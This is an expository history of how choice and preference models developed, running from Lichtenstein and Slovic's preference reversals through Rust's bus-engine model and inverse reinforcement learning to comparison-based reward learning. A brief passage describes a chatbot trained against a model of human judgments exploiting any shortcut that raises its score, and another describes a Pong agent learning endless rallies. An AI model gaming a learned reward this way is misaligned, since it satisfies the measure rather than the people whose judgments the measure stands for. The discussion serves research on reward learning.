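In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the Oregon psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported an inconsistency that was much easier to reproduce. They paired bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One bet in each pair, the P bet, was fairly safe, such as a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other, the $ bet, offered a bigger prize with a lower chance of winning, such as a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. If both answers reflect the same utilities, people should ask a higher price for the bet they chose.

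| Experiment | After choosing the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | After choosing the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real payoffs | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain this. They assumed that people had one true preference and misreported it at random, with separate error rates for choosing and pricing. No error rates could fit the results of any of the three experiments.

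They proposed that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but not far enough. The students' selling prices for $ bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while their prices for P bets were about right. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the second experiment, the size of the possible losses affected only people's choices, and the size of the prizes affected only their prices.

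Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with one of the students who played for real. He had chosen the P bet over the $ bet all three times, and priced the P bet at 400 points each time. His prices for the $ bet were 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the P bet he preferred, and then buy the P bet back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and hold no bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Economists call someone in this position a money pump. The experimenters explained the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 students. Of these, 6 changed their answers after a little persuasion and 3 more after hearing about the money pump. The other 2 refused, saying their answers reflected their true feelings.

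In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott said they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations for the reversals, including weak incentives, confusion, and the possibility that participants might suspect the experimenters of deceiving them because they were psychologists. They tried to rule out as many of these as they could. People who had chosen the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet 56 percent of the time without real payoffs and 70 percent of the time with them. Grether and Plott conceded that the results suggested "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". They still recommended keeping the economic theory of choice, because no rival explained as much.

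In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people's ratings of how attractive a bet was followed the same pattern as their choices, and that only the prices they gave were different. Comparing chatbot answers and rating them therefore need not give conflicting results. But a researcher who infers a utility function from one kind of human response needs a reason to think that another kind would have given the same function.

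### Options that change the choice without being chosen

The fixes for the red bus problem all make similar options compete more closely. In 1982, three researchers at Duke University reported that adding a new option can instead make people more likely to choose the existing option it most resembles.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among products described by two features. One beer cost $1.80 and had a quality score of 50, while another cost $2.60 and scored 70. Some students also saw a decoy, a third beer that cost $1.80 and scored 40, so it was plainly worse than the first beer but not plainly worse than the second. Only about 2 percent of students chose the decoys, but adding a decoy raised the share choosing the product plainly better than it by 9.2 points on average across six kinds of product. For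 one car the share rose from 44 to 66 percent. The average increase was 16 points for television sets but only 2 for lotteries, and in 6 of the 24 comparisons the share didn't rise.

The decoy effect violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing option more popular. Every random utility model implies regularity, whatever the distribution of the noise. In such a model, a person picks the first beer only if its total is the highest, and adding a third beer cannot raise that total above the second beer's. Nested logit, correlated probit and the generalised extreme value models are all random utility models, so none can produce the effect. Huber and colleagues noted that Luce had written in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet contradicted.

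An option can also gain share by being in the middle, even without an inferior decoy. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) tested this compromise effect on 372 students and found that an option's share rose by 17.5 points on average when it was the compromise. In the cleanest case, every student could choose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2 percent chance of corroding, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4 percent chance. Some students also read about a 10-hour battery that never corroded but was unavailable, and 66 percent of them chose the 12-hour battery. Others read about an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6 percent chance of corroding, and only 40 percent of them chose the 12-hour battery. A model based only on the available options must predict the same share in both groups.

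Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can justify, for example by saying "it is better than that one" or "it has a bit of both". In a test, some students expected to defend their choices in front of the class, while others were promised confidentiality. The decoy effect was about 17 points larger for the students who expected to defend their choices. The compromise effect was hardly any larger, so the test supported the explanation more strongly for decoys than for compromises.

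Simonson also showed how McFadden's formula could account for the other products on offer. A product's score included its utility plus a bonus if it clearly beat another product. He estimated that having such a decoy multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 3, or by 5 among students who expected to justify their choices. Being the compromise multiplied the odds by about 1.9. These bonuses improve the formula's predictions, but they make a product's score depend on what else is on offer.

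### Preferences made on the spot

By the 1990s psychologists had a general account of these results. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often have no ready-made preference. They construct one when asked, by a method that depends on the question. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had illustrated the idea in 1990 with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Like the first umpire, Thurstone's observer has an imperfect view of something that already exists. Slovic thought people deciding about unfamiliar or complicated things were often like the third.

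Survey researchers had reached a more pessimistic version of this conclusion three decades earlier. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to a question had little correlation with the answers they had given months before. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish such "non-attitudes" from constructed preferences. Someone who constructs a preference weighs real considerations, so the answer carries some information about them, whereas someone with no attitude answers only to be polite to the interviewer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a random utility model does not separate the two cases.

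### How defenders of the model replied

The oldest defence of the theory is that it was never meant to describe how people think. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming he knows the relevant geometry and calculates in his head, even if he does neither. Economists could likewise treat people as if they maximised utility, so long as the predictions were accurate. This is a good defence of the San Francisco rail forecast, where individual errors largely cancelled, but a weaker one of a system that also acts on the estimated utilities.

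A second reply was that people in experiments have little reason to think hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic had evidence against this before Grether and Plott did. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they repeated their experiment in a Las Vegas casino and found the same reversals, for losing bets as well as winning ones. Simonson cited studies of the decoy effect in which participants played one of the gambles they chose, and the effect still appeared.

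Experience in markets made more difference. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), Grether and James Cox had people price the bets in a repeated auction. After five rounds, their bids were generally consistent with their choices, and reversals in the predicted direction were no more common than reversals in the opposite direction. People who priced the bets individually had similar results at first but different ones by the end, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. This is the strongest of the replies, but it applies only to people who can notice that they lose something by being inconsistent, and labelers don't usually lose money when they contradict an earlier judgment.

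Tversky argued that people's mental shortcuts save effort and usually give nearly the right answer, as long as the world isn't designed to exploit them, and Lichtenstein and Slovic agreed. That condition is reasonable for someone buying beer. It is less safe to assume when developers train a chatbot to score as highly as possible on a model of people's judgments, because training tends to reinforce any shortcut that raises the score.

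### Sen and the last apple

These replies all concern whether people choose consistently. The economist Amartya Sen argued in papers from 1973, 1977 and 1993 that consistency was the wrong thing to look for.

Sen first attacked the inference from choice to preference. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. The prisoners might stay silent out of a sense of duty, following a rule that makes them both better off. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices would conclude that each prefers silence, when each would prefer to confess and go home sooner.

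*Rational Fools* (1977) generalised the point by separating sympathy from commitment. If you help someone who is being tortured because seeing it makes you feel ill, you are acting from sympathy, and helping makes you feel better too. If it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a utility function, but commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Habit can have the same effect, since a person may keep buying the same thing even when it isn't the best choice for them. A single ranking can show what people choose, how well off they are and what they think is right only if all three agree.

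In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen challenged the requirement that choices be consistent with one another. A polite dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. The guest chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. This violates Samuelson's kind of consistency, even though the guest has the same aim in both cases, which is to have an apple without taking the last one. The options on a menu can also convey information. You might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because you learn something from the offer about the evening ahead.

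Consistent choices do not prove that a person has the kind of preference ordering economists wanted to infer, because the choices may serve duty or habit instead of the person's own good. A person with steady aims can also choose inconsistently, so inconsistent choices do not rule out such an ordering.

Describing the options more carefully can make the guest's choices consistent, because "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different things to take. But the analyst has to decide which descriptions to allow. If every change of menu creates new options, no pattern of choices can count as inconsistent, and the theory stops predicting anything. To allow this redescription for the apple but not for the decoy beer, the analyst has to know about table manners, and that knowledge doesn't come from the choices. Sen's main point in 1993 was that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent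 without reference to something outside them, such as the person's aims or values.

### Which part of the model each objection threatens

The objections don't all damage the same part of the model, and they call for different repairs.

| Part under threat | Objections | What a repair would need |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the utility function | Allais's gambles | Another way of combining utilities with probabilities |
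| Noise | Tversky's cycles, preference reversals | Errors that depend on the features people compare and the question they answer |
| Role of the menu | Decoys, compromises, the last apple | Terms for the other options on view |
| Link from choice to welfare | Duty, habit, constructed preferences | Evidence from outside the choices |

A researcher can hope to improve everything except the link to welfare by using a richer formula and more data. That link is different because two people can produce the same data for opposite reasons. The guest becomes more likely to take an apple when a second apple appears, and the shopper becomes more likely to take the $1.80 beer when a worse beer appears. Simonson's method could fit both choices with a bonus that depends on the menu. A machine should keep the bonus when serving the guest, who cares about not taking the last apple, but should probably drop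 it when serving the shopper. The machine can't determine from the formula which of the two it is serving.

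## How economists and computer scientists separately inferred rewards from behaviour, 1964 to 2026

The experiments on beers and calculator batteries involved single choices, but many decisions matter mainly because of their later effects. A company that replaces a bus engine pays now and benefits for years. To infer utilities from such a decision, an observer has to separate what the decision-maker gets immediately from what they expect later. Engineers, economists and computer scientists worked on this problem mostly separately.

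The engineer Rudolf Kalman raised an early version of the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 1964, when he asked whether an observer can work out from a control system's behaviour what quantity that behaviour minimises. Suppose an autopilot turns a boat back towards its course at a rate of k times the heading error. If this rule minimises the total over time of a × error² + b × (turning rate)², then k equals √(a / b). An observer who measures k = 2 can conclude that a is four times b, but cannot recover either value, because doubling both would leave the autopilot's behaviour unchanged.

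*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour from Kalman into the economics of the 1970s. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives dealt with actions that have immediate results. In 1978 Thomas Sargent studied a dynamic version of the problem, using firms' demand for labour over time. He assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the future match the actual probabilities.

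Economists also had a reason to estimate people's preferences instead of just summarising their behaviour. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's best decisions change when government policy changes, so a pattern in past behaviour may not hold after the reform a forecaster wants to study. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data show little about what a lower tax would do. Rust and four colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under the high tax, then calculated how the same people would behave under other taxes. They found that taxing new cars less and petrol more could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

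### Harold Zurcher's buses

Harold Zurcher managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep each bus's engine or pay for a new one. In 1987 the economist John Rust treated Zurcher's decisions as the result of an optimal plan and estimated the costs that best explained them. *Rust (1987) Part 1*, a set of course notes, has students repeat the exercise.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the method works. Every engine is either sound or worn. A sound engine costs nothing extra to run, but has a 10 percent chance of wearing out each month. A worn engine costs 2 a month in repairs until Zurcher replaces it. Replacing it costs 8 and gives him a sound engine the following month. He gives next month's costs 90 percent as much weight as this month's.

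The standard method for solving such a problem comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value of a state as the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. With the costs above, the best action is to replace every worn engine immediately. A real manager may treat two buses in the same recorded condition differently, and a model that gives either decision a probability of zero cannot explain the data.

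Rust's solution was to extend McFadden's random utility model to sequences of choices. Each month Zurcher also knows things that aren't in the records, such as whether a mechanic is free, and Rust represented these by adding independent Gumbel noise to the reward of each action. The derivation for a single choice still works, except that the fixed utility of an action now includes its consequences:

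Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V over the possible next states)

V(s) = log(the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a)

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a).

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor (0.9 for Zurcher), Q is the value of an action including future rewards, and V is the value of being in a state before seeing that month's noise. The noise has an average of zero, and β is 1, so costs are in units set by the size of the noise. The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. The logarithm replaces the value of the best action in Bellman's equation because a person who can pick the better of two noisy options expects to do better than either option would on average.

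Solving the equation gives a value of -6.1 for a sound engine and -12.8 for a worn one. Keeping a worn engine is therefore worth -2 + 0.9 × -12.8, and replacing it is worth -8 + 0.9 × -6.1, both about -13.5. Although a new engine costs four times as much as another month of repairs, the two actions have almost the same value, so Zurcher replaces a worn engine 51 percent of the time.

Rust wanted to estimate the costs behind Zurcher's decisions. His program started with a guess at the costs, solved the soft Bellman equation, computed how probable Zurcher's actual decisions were under that guess, and then adjusted the costs to make those decisions more probable. Solving the equation again for every guess was slow. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of the repeated solving by using the observed frequency of each action. These frequencies already contain information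 about the future, because the log odds between two actions equal the difference between their Q values.

The method makes strong assumptions besides optimal planning. It assumes that Zurcher's beliefs about how fast engines wear out are correct, and that each month's noise is independent of the last, which would be false if a mechanic were off sick all winter. The red bus problem also remains. If the analyst lists two identical suppliers of new engines as separate actions, the predicted replacement rate rises from 51 to 56 percent.

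Dynamic discrete choice models also relied on revealed preference. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, a 2010 survey by Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira, names it as the principle behind the field's estimates. If Zurcher kept old engines out of habit, the kind of motive Sen had warned about, anyone using Rust's method would conclude that old engines were cheap to run.

In a 1985 working paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, Rust noted that the statistics of random processes and the theory of controlling them had both become well developed with little contact between the two fields, for reasons he called unclear.

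### Computer scientists pose the problem again

When Russell (1998) proposed inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, he knew that economists had already worked on inferring rewards from behaviour. The three-page abstract's references include Sargent's labour paper, Keeney and Raiffa's book and a paper by Rust, along with studies of how horses change gait and how bees forage.

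The connection to economics was less visible in the papers that developed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) adapted the approach to teaching machines by demonstration. Neither paper's abstract mentions economics, although abstracts have little room for earlier work. Even Rawat and Rust date IRL to the 2000 paper rather than to the earlier abstract that cited Rust.

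Ng and Russell started from the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, if every action always earns zero, all behaviour is optimal. They therefore looked for the reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible, within some limit on the size of the rewards, which became known as the maximum-margin approach. If Zurcher always replaced worn engines, the method would consider all the costs that make this his best plan and pick those that make departing from it most expensive. That gives a single answer, but there is no particular reason to think that departing from the plan would really have cost Zurcher so much.

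Abbeel and Ng found that for some purposes the true reward doesn't matter. Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, distance from other cars and time spent in the right-hand lane. If a machine's drives have the same average total of every feature as the driver's, they earn the same average reward whatever the weights are, so the machine can do as well as the driver without anyone knowing the weights. This helps engineers who want a car to drive like an expert on similar roads, but it would have been little use for the Danish tax study, where people faced conditions that nobody had observed.

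Both methods treat the demonstrator as nearly perfect. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that a researcher's list of features always misses something the demonstrator cared about.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir had already allowed for noisy choices in 2007 with Bayesian IRL. Their method assigns a starting probability to each possible reward function, uses the logit choice rule to calculate how likely the observed actions would be under each, and updates the probabilities. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method selects the most probable reward if the researcher starts out believing that most rewards are close to zero. The earlier method had therefore contained an assumption about what rewards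 are like.

### The same equations from entropy

Ziebart's group began with Abbeel and Ng's condition that the model should match the person's average feature totals. Many patterns of behaviour can meet this condition, so in 2008 the group proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, which is the least committal, as the physicist Edwin Jaynes had recommended in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero if one option is certain and 0.69 for an even split between two.

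The 2008 version also counted randomness in the environment, which made the modelled person too fond of risk. Ziebart's group corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices. They tested the approach on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes they had held back from training.

Matching the features while maximising entropy amounts to maximising a reward plus entropy, where the reward is a weighted sum of the features. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows how this leads to the economists' equations. In a single state, Q(a) is the value of action a and p(a) is its probability.

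1. Choose the probabilities to maximise the sum of p(a) × Q(a), plus the entropy, which is minus the sum of p(a) × log p(a).
2. At the maximum, Q(a) - log p(a) must be the same number for every action. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from one action to another would raise the total.
3. So p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)), which is the logit choice rule.
4. Substituting these probabilities into the total gives log(the sum of exp(Q(a))), which is Rust's formula for V.

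This derivation has no Gumbel noise or hidden information, but it gives the same values as Rust's model. For example, when two actions are equally good, the person in Rust's model picks whichever has the better noise that month, and the better of two Gumbel terms with an average of zero is worth 0.69 on average. In the entropy model, the person gains the same 0.69 by choosing each action half the time. More generally, Kang proves that if the noise has the standard size and entropy has a weight of 1, the two models give every action the same value and every observable sequence of events the same probability, so no amount of behavioural data could tell them apart.

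### Hidden reasons, mistakes or a taste for variety

If Zurcher keeps a worn engine in a month when the model slightly favours replacing it, Rust's model explains the choice by a good reason that isn't in the records, while Bayesian IRL explains it as a mistake.

The mistake model uses the same choice rule, but Rawat and Rust point out that it takes its values from the ordinary Bellman equation instead of the soft one, so the person plans as if they will never make an error and then makes errors. With the costs above, Zurcher replaces a worn engine 65 percent of the time in the mistake model and 51 percent in Rust's. In Rust's model, keeping a worn engine lets Zurcher wait for a month when replacing it is convenient, so the noise is useful to him. In the mistake model the noise isn't useful, so waiting is less attractive. An analyst who knew the costs could tell which model fitted better,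 but one who had to estimate them could adjust them until either model gave 51 percent.

Taken literally, the entropy model describes a person who likes to vary what they do. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own decisions. That seems right as psychology, but Ziebart's argument is mainly about how much an observer should assume, and it doesn't require Zurcher to enjoy variety. Economists have since suggested another meaning for the entropy term. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that if entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, a person who gathers information optimally also chooses by a logit rule. Their result covers one-off choices, and extending it to sequences would require tracking what the person learns from one choice to the next.

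Zurcher's employer would have to choose among these readings of his behaviour before giving his job to a machine. If he had hidden reasons, the machine should get the missing information before overruling him. If he made mistakes, it should replace the engine whenever replacing scores higher. If he liked variety, it should keep replacing worn engines about half the time.

### A perfect fit and a wrong prediction

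Even an analyst who knows what the noise means cannot recover the reward from behaviour in one environment. Rawat and Rust give a simple demonstration. Set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of its observed probability:

r(s, a) = log P(a in state s).

This estimate fits any behaviour perfectly. If every state has a value of zero, then Q(s, a) is log P(a in state s), and the logit rule returns the observed probabilities. The zero values also satisfy the soft Bellman equation, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

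For the worn engine, the estimated cost is 0.72 for running it another month and 0.67 for replacing it. The real costs are 2 and 8. Replacement looks cheaper because the estimate includes the future benefits of a new engine in the immediate reward.

If the supplier switches to a less durable engine, which has a 50 percent chance of wearing out each month instead of 10 percent, new engines become a worse investment. The real Zurcher would then replace a worn engine only 6 percent of the time. The estimated reward still predicts 51 percent because its values are zero in any environment, so nothing about the engines can affect the prediction.

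| | True costs | Log of the choice probability | Analyst assumes replacing costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a worn engine for a month | 2 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| Replacing it | 8 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Share replaced with the old engines | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Share replaced with the less durable engines | 6% | 51% | 26% |

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described how to make many more such estimates. Their method assigns any number h to each state, then adds γ × (the average h of the next state) - h(the current state) to every reward. The additions cancel over time, so the person's best behaviour doesn't change. Cao and colleagues proved that if a person follows the soft Bellman equation with a known discount factor and noise level, each assignment of values to the states gives exactly one reward that fits, and no other rewards fit. The bus example has three unknown rewards and one observed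 percentage, which leaves two free numbers, one for each state. The ambiguity is much worse than in the poem comparisons, where the only freedom within a prompt was one constant added to every score.

Lucas's argument about economic policy therefore also applies to machines. A self-driving car could learn a reward from city drivers that fits their behaviour perfectly and then drive badly in the countryside. Justin Fu and colleagues found such a failure in 2018 with the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot. After they trained it with a popular imitation method and disabled two of its legs, it could no longer move properly. When they used an IRL method designed to separate the reward from the environment, the ant could use the learned reward to develop a crawl.

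### Anchors and second environments

Economists usually solve the problem by assuming they already know some of the rewards. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar set out the conditions for this in 2002. In each state, the analyst needs to know the reward for one action, now often called an anchor action. In Zurcher's case, the analyst might know that running a sound engine costs nothing extra and might have an invoice showing that a replacement costs 8. These two figures and the 51 percent determine the values of both states, and the analyst can then calculate that running a worn engine costs 2 a month.

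The analyst can't tell from the data whether the anchor is wrong. In the last column of the table, the analyst assumes that replacing an engine costs 4. The model still fits perfectly, but it predicts that Zurcher will replace 26 percent of worn engines after the change instead of 6 percent. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". An analyst who takes the replacement cost from an invoice, for example, leaves out the time the bus spends off the road.

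Cao and colleagues proved that a second environment can replace the anchor. If an analyst observes people with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, their behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. An analyst who had seen Zurcher with both kinds of engine could recover both costs, relative to running a sound engine, without an invoice. But if the two kinds wore out at nearly the same rate, small errors in the observed percentages would cause large errors in the estimated costs.

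The second remedy seems better where researchers can use it, because it relies on evidence instead of an assumption about the reward. A roboticist can ask someone to repeat a task with the obstacles moved, but an economist can rarely change how long a whole city's engines last. The remedy also assumes that the person's reward stays the same and they understand the new environment.

Fu and colleagues proved that their method recovers the reward, up to a constant, when the reward depends only on the state and each action in a given state always has the same result. Neither condition holds for Zurcher, because his reward includes the cost of replacing an engine, which depends on the action, and engines wear out at random.

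All of these remedies require the analyst to know what the person believes. In a 2025 study of professional tennis players, Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong reversed the usual procedure by inferring beliefs from a known reward. A server's reward is obviously winning the game, so they could use the direction of serves to estimate what servers believed about their chances.

Myrto Kalouptsidi and two colleagues showed in 2021 that, for certain changes in the environment, every reward that fits the original data leads to the same prediction. An analyst who wants one of those predictions does not need to determine which reward is correct.

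### How the fields found each other again

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) wrote that robotics and economics had studied the same problem in parallel. They pointed out that Rust's recursion is identical to the one Ziebart derived, and they used Hotz and Miller's shortcut in an IRL algorithm that ran up to five times faster than the standard method in their tests. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a 179-page survey, covers the connection between maximum entropy methods and economics in about one page.

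In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) proved that Rust's method and Ziebart's 2010 method are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. They also compared both methods with two of the economists' approximations, which ran between 7 and 103 times faster. On the largest grid they tested, one of these approximations, Hotz and Miller's method, took under two minutes, while Ziebart's method took about three hours.

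The shortcuts need good estimates of how often the expert takes each action in each state, which requires many demonstrations. On a simple obstacle course with few demonstrations, Ziebart's method did well and the shortcuts did poorly. With plenty of data, all the methods performed about equally well. The paper's acknowledgements include Robert Miller, one of the two economists behind the shortcut, so by then researchers in the two fields were in personal contact as well as sharing mathematics.

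Reward learning theorists have also modelled the economists' identification problem, as well as citing it. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that Magnac and Thesmar had reached a result similar to their own description of the rewards that fit observed behaviour. They also took up a concern from the 2002 paper about when rewards can be identified. They proved that behaviour in a single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the reward stays the same over time, the task ends at a known point and the available actions are varied enough.

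The two fields are still only partly connected. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers in 2024 derived the logit policy from random utility and Gumbel noise, independently of the economists who had done so in the 1980s. In *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, O'Briant (2024) was still working to connect Rust's method with the early methods of Ng, Russell and Abbeel. The bus course notes, however, treat the two fields' names for the problem as synonyms.

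A 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang combined methods from both fields to examine why people keep reading stories published in instalments. The state included the text of the chapters, which made it too large for Rust's original method, so they used Fu's IRL method with neural networks. That method doesn't guarantee the right reward when rewards depend on actions, so they anchored the rewards with an assumption from economics, that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on. They concluded that a publisher could earn more by making the weaker episodes free and charging for the most gripping ones.

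IRL has also been applied to much larger problems than one man's decisions about buses. A team working on Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and reported route recommendations 16 to 24 percent better by its measure of quality. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

In the title of a paper that Russell cited in 1998, Rust asked whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality. Rawat and Rust return to the question at the end of their survey. They conclude that "we evidently cannot be perfectly rational optimizers", because AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, beats every human player. They found relatively little work in either field on inferring the rewards of people who are not perfectly rational.

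## How choices between two options came to train robots and language models, 2000 to 2026

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task. Nobody can show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people could say which of two attempts looks more like one. To turn those answers into a reward, researchers need a formula that links choices to rewards, and different groups took theirs from quite different sources.

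### From advising people to training robots

In the early 2000s, computer scientists working on preferences mostly wanted to give people advice. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, started from how utilities vary in a population and chose each question by how much the answer was likely to improve the final decision. Craig Boutilier (2002) treated the questioning as a planning problem in which every question imposes a burden and the answers can be wrong. This work stayed close to von Neumann and Morgenstern, since the questions were typically about gambles.

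*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani (2005), modeled simple comparisons with normal noise, which for two options gives the simplest version of Thurstone's law. Eric Brochu and two colleagues used comparisons in 2007 to help digital artists find the right look for a material, and put the econometricians' term "discrete choice data" in their title. In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used the logit rule to model how people guess a stranger's goal from the path the stranger takes.

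Many early roboticists did not use a probability formula. According to Jeon and colleagues, most methods that recovered a reward from comparisons, such as one that Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2011, only required the preferred motion to score at least as high as the other. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each answer then splits the set of possible rewards in two and rules out one part, which may contain the right reward if the person answered wrongly. Rachel Holladay and colleagues used the logit rule in 2016, so that a surprising answer made some rewards less probable without excluding them. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues followed in 2017 with a method that generated motions from scratch for people to compare.

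In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli asked for comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. But in their experiments they generated the answers with their own model of the person, so the results could not show whether real people answer as the model did.

### Backflips in under an hour

Christiano and colleagues took over this format in 2017 and put real people and deep neural networks into it. Three processes ran at the same time:

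1. The robot or game-playing program acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted its policy to raise the reward that a network predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of clips of this behaviour and showed them to a person, who could prefer one, call them equally good or decline to compare them.
3. The network adjusted its predicted rewards to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

Each clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula is the sum of the rewards predicted at each moment in the clip. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. Asking about clips worked much better than asking about single frames, partly because people needed a while to understand what they were looking at.

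Christiano and colleagues tested their method mostly on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the program. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same learning algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the algorithm seldom overtook one by chance. Training the backflip, which had no reward function, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time.

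The assumption that people answer at random 10 percent of the time changes the formula to

P(A over B) = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B))) + 0.1 × 0.5.

The first term cannot exceed 0.9 and the second is always 0.05, which together give the 95 percent cap.

The modification matters most when someone picks a clip that the network scores much lower than the other. If the gap is 5, the plain formula pushes the two scores together with a force of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Under the modified formula the push is only 0.11, because the formula allows for a slip. This reduces the effect of careless clicks, but it also makes the scores slower to change when the person is right and the network is badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues removed several parts of their system one at a time to measure what each contributed, but they did not report doing this for the 10 percent assumption.

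When a person judged two clips equally good, the system counted half a vote for each. It discarded every pair that a person declined to compare, so the remaining data satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom by construction.

In one of the removal experiments, the network learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The early comparisons hadn't covered the behaviour that training later produced, and economists had faced a similar problem when policies changed. To address this, Christiano and colleagues kept asking for new comparisons as the behaviour changed.

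### Reading everything as a choice

In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed a way to read all feedback as logit choices. It requires a set of options and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behaviour. The sentence "Do not go into the water" doesn't name a motion, so the researcher might ground it in all the motions that stay dry. A robot could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. The robot can work this out by comparing the sentence with others the person could have used.

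The method also covers signals that don't look like choices. People tend to praise or scold a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues treat a scolding as a preference for the expected motion over the actual one. They also treat a reward function that an engineer wrote as a choice among those the engineer might have written, which makes it evidence about the true reward.

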